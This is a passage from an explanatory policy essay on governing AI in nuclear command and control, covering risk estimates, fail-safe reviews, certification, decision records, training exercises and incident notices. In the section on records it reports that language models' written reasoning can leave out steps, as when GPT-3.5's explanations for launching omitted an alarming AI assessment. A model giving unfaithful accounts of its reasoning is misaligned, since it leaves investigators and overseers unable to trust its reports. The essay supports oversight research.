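| Sensors fail independently | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 23,000 |

None of these arrangements meets the limit of 1 in 10 million, although they all have a human in the loop. Separating the sensors cuts the risk about a hundredfold, compared with fiftyfold for an independent check by the president.

The figures for human behaviour in this example are guesses, and real estimates would be only somewhat better. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human behaviour and organisational culture badly. No one can confirm the total by testing, because that would take about 30 million years without an accident. Analysts instead have to multiply estimates for the parts, and one hidden link between two parts can make the answer wrong by a factor of a hundred. Reactor regulators have kept some fixed requirements, including layers of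 backup, for similar reasons.

A limit on accidental launches also covers only the "never" half of the always/never dilemma. A system that never reported an attack would meet this limit, so commanders would insist on a second limit for missed attacks, and the two limits would conflict.

Saltini and Pan expect some of these difficulties. They say states may find that the risk is impossible to quantify, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high, and that either finding would be useful. This is the best argument for their proposal. To draw even a rough event tree, somebody would have to ask whether the two sensors share software. A risk figure is much less convincing as a treaty commitment, because each government would be assessing itself.

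### Fail-safe reviews

A *fail-safe review* is an independent, comprehensive and periodic examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues cite one the United States conducted in 2022 and recommend that future reviews cover technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state. It argues that three assumptions behind the older reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It adds that frontier model developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many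 nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise. It would also have to examine both nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations that feed into it.

Such a team could find the shared model by tracing each sensor's data from the antenna to the president's briefing. The law doesn't require anyone to do this, and the separate tests in the false-warning case missed the shared model. The team would need the power to question contractors and to report to someone outside the command that owns the system. Without those powers, it would be another group whose warnings a manager could ignore.

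The main weakness of periodic reviews is their timing. Engineers can replace a model overnight, so a review held every few years might approve a system that has been replaced by the time a crisis comes. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever a change affects what two supposedly independent sources have in common. This would delay some upgrades, including ones that fix faults.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for more continuous oversight, with military officials reporting regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and independent auditors checking their practices. Reviews are practical because a country benefits from its own even if no rival conducts one. The American review of 2022 did not depend on Russia or China doing the same.

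### Names and records

A review can find a fault without making anyone responsible for fixing it. A certification rule would require a named official to sign a statement about a warning or decision-support system before it enters service. For the false-warning case, the statement would have to list where AI processes the data, which sensors share software, and what the tests left out. The official would have to sign again after each important change, as would any successor on taking over the post.

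Some governments have taken small steps in this direction. Su and colleagues quote a January 2025 opinion on military AI in general, in which the French defence ministry's ethics committee calls for "clear chains of responsibility" whatever functions an AI system performs. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while making it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). But someone still has to decide which person will answer to a court or a committee, because software can't.

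A certifier needs the power to keep a system out of service, because without it they are only a convenient person to blame. They also need a written record of any objection that a superior overruled. Certification would help little during an alarm unless a duty officer on the call could see the separate sensor readings and interrupt.

The record should preserve what the machine advised, what data it used, which version was running, what each person saw on screen, and who objected. Such a record might have helped after the 1979 false alarm, which nobody could fully reproduce.

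Adding a language model's written reasoning to the record may not show investigators why the software ranked a nuclear response first. Many models write out their working before they answer, but they can leave out steps, and what they write may not match the process that produced the answer. In Tao's test, for example, most of GPT-3.5's explanations for launching left out the alarming AI assessment it had just received.

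So a log could contain a recommendation with no reasoning, or a tidy explanation that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. This makes logs much less useful for finding out why a model gave its advice, but it hardly affects the rest of the record. Investigators could still establish that the general saw a combined assessment, that nobody displayed the radar data separately, and that one model had processed both feeds. If the model and its inputs had been saved, investigators could also run it again without the radar data and see whether the ranking changed. That would show whether the advice depended on the radar data, though not the full reason for it.

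Written reasoning is available only from language models, which might draft summaries or rank options, and not from programs that classify missile plumes. Lin points out that machine learning finds statistical patterns, so it can't give a causal explanation of its conclusions without other techniques.

Records also have drawbacks. A complete log of a warning system would be valuable to foreign spies, and officers might speak less frankly if they know investigators may read their words. After a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to read the log. It would be most useful after exercises and minor false alarms, when people can still correct the system.

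### Exercises with wrong advice

Tao's experiment suggested that people check a machine more carefully after they have seen it fail, so several specialists want training in which the machine sometimes gives wrong advice. Organisers have to make it wrong often enough that officers don't learn to trust it, but not so often that they learn to ignore it.

The illustrative error rates suggest how often exercises should use false alarms. In a severe crisis, about half of single alarms are false, so half of the exercises that begin with one alarm should use a false one. When two sensors with a shared fault agree, about one alarm in eleven is false, so a crew that practised this situation every month would face a false alarm about once a year. Officers would learn that sensors that agree are usually right but occasionally disastrously wrong, which is difficult to teach in a classroom.

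Deepfakes are worth simulating as well as the machine's errors. Su and colleagues recommend training policymakers and diplomats to detect AI-generated content, and note that deepfakes spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An exercise could include a convincing video of an enemy leader announcing an attack, together with an accurate software warning that the video is fake.

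These exercises are cheap compared with new satellites, but they take up the time of very senior people. A president who skips them leaves the most important participant untrained. They also carry some risk, because people have mistaken practice orders and simulated attacks for real ones. Organisers would need to isolate the practice network and tell other nuclear powers about large exercises in advance.

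### Incident notices and shared definitions

A state whose drone fires by mistake needs a way to tell the other side quickly. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. They point to the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 US–Russian agreement on a link for cyber incidents. They also suggest copying the 1972 and 1989 agreements between Washington and Moscow that set rules for military encounters. Those agreements regulated behaviour, so neither side had to inspect the other's equipment.

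However, an attacker can also claim an accident. A notice would be more believable if the sender also took a visible step that limited its own forces, such as grounding every drone that runs the same software. The sender could list in the notice which systems it had switched off, and the other side could watch for an hour to see whether they stayed off. This might work for a drone strike, but it would not help in the false-warning case, where the American missiles are already on their way.

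Notices also depend on agreement about what counts as an AI incident, and the existing vocabulary is poor. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while in the United States it also covers the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing forces. The two governments could therefore promise human control over "NC3" and mean different things.

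Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. But the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* also records an objection to putting terms such as "explainability" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. According to Su and colleagues, some governments without nuclear weapons fear that promising human control might make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear strike. The United States left that promise out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it was looking for supporters.

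Negotiators could define specific functions instead of general ideas such as "meaningful human control". The statement "an officer can see each sensor's own reading" is easier to translate, and a government can say whether it is true without describing the sensor.

### Five principles for national restraint

Lin's article, published in the Texas National Security Review, proposes five principles:

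1. Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command and control.
2. The risks of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture, including its forces and doctrine.
3. International agreements to limit AI in this area are very unlikely, because states couldn't verify them.
4. Each country can reduce the risks from its own AI.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

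On the first principle, Lin observes that a fully automated chain from satellite to recommendation would count as having a human in the loop, even though the leader would know only what the machine reported. His main example for the fifth principle is the Pentagon's continuous vetting of people who work with nuclear weapons. AI could flag signs of trouble, such as financial problems or drug misuse, for a human to review.

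The fourth principle comes with six signs that a use is lower-risk. The table applies them to predictive maintenance, one of Lin's examples, and to the warning software in the false-warning case.

| Mark of lower risk | Predictive maintenance | Warning software in the false-warning case |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly, in image recognition |
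| Humans have time to review the output | Yes | No |
| People can check the output against the facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | For missile tests, but not for attacks |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | No, because both sensors depend on it |
| Something can limit the damage | Yes, a spare part | Not after launch |

Lin believes nobody can reduce these marks to a single measure, whereas Saltini and Pan want one number. His list is much easier to use, and an official could go through it in an afternoon. But simply counting the marks would be misleading, because having no commercial equivalent matters much less than having no time to review the output. A government could use the list to reject bad ideas early and use the event tree only for systems that pass.

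### Secrecy, verification and deterrence

Whether states can agree on any of these safeguards is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that laureates and other experts called in July for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. The treaty would need to define "reckless", because governments would otherwise describe their own integration as careful.

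Lin's third principle is the strongest argument against such agreements. Even inspectors who could examine the code actually running might miss a violation, because a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

He is persuasive about agreements to give up an advantage, such as software that tracks enemy submarines, because each side would gain by cheating. But a government that broke a promise to keep one warning channel separate would mainly increase its own risk of starting a war by mistake. It might still cheat to save money or time, but its rivals would have less to fear from being deceived. Perry World House adds that because much AI comes from companies, some standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement could refer to those without exposing classified programmes.

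Military officials will also object that reviews, certifiers and reports would reveal weaknesses. That is a good reason to keep the findings secret, but not to hide whether a review took place, who signed the certificate or which questions the reviewers asked. The Arms Control Association's proposal to report to an international group of experts is harder to defend, because even a general account of where AI is used might help an attacker. Governments would probably start with reports that contain very little detail.

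The objection from deterrence applies mainly to the proposals for more time. An enemy who believed that the United States would wait might be more willing to attack its silos and command centres. However, the enemy couldn't verify that promise any more than the others, so it would have to plan for the president launching anyway. It would also still face retaliation from US submarines. A promise to wait therefore weakens deterrence less than critics fear, but because it can't be verified, it also does less to reassure Moscow.

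This reply works for countries with secure submarines. A country with a few vulnerable missiles could lose all ability to retaliate if it waited, and a rule requiring it to wait might lead it to build more missiles or let officers in the field order a launch. For such a country, the separate warning channel is a better place to start, because it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch without requiring the leader to accept a later deadline.
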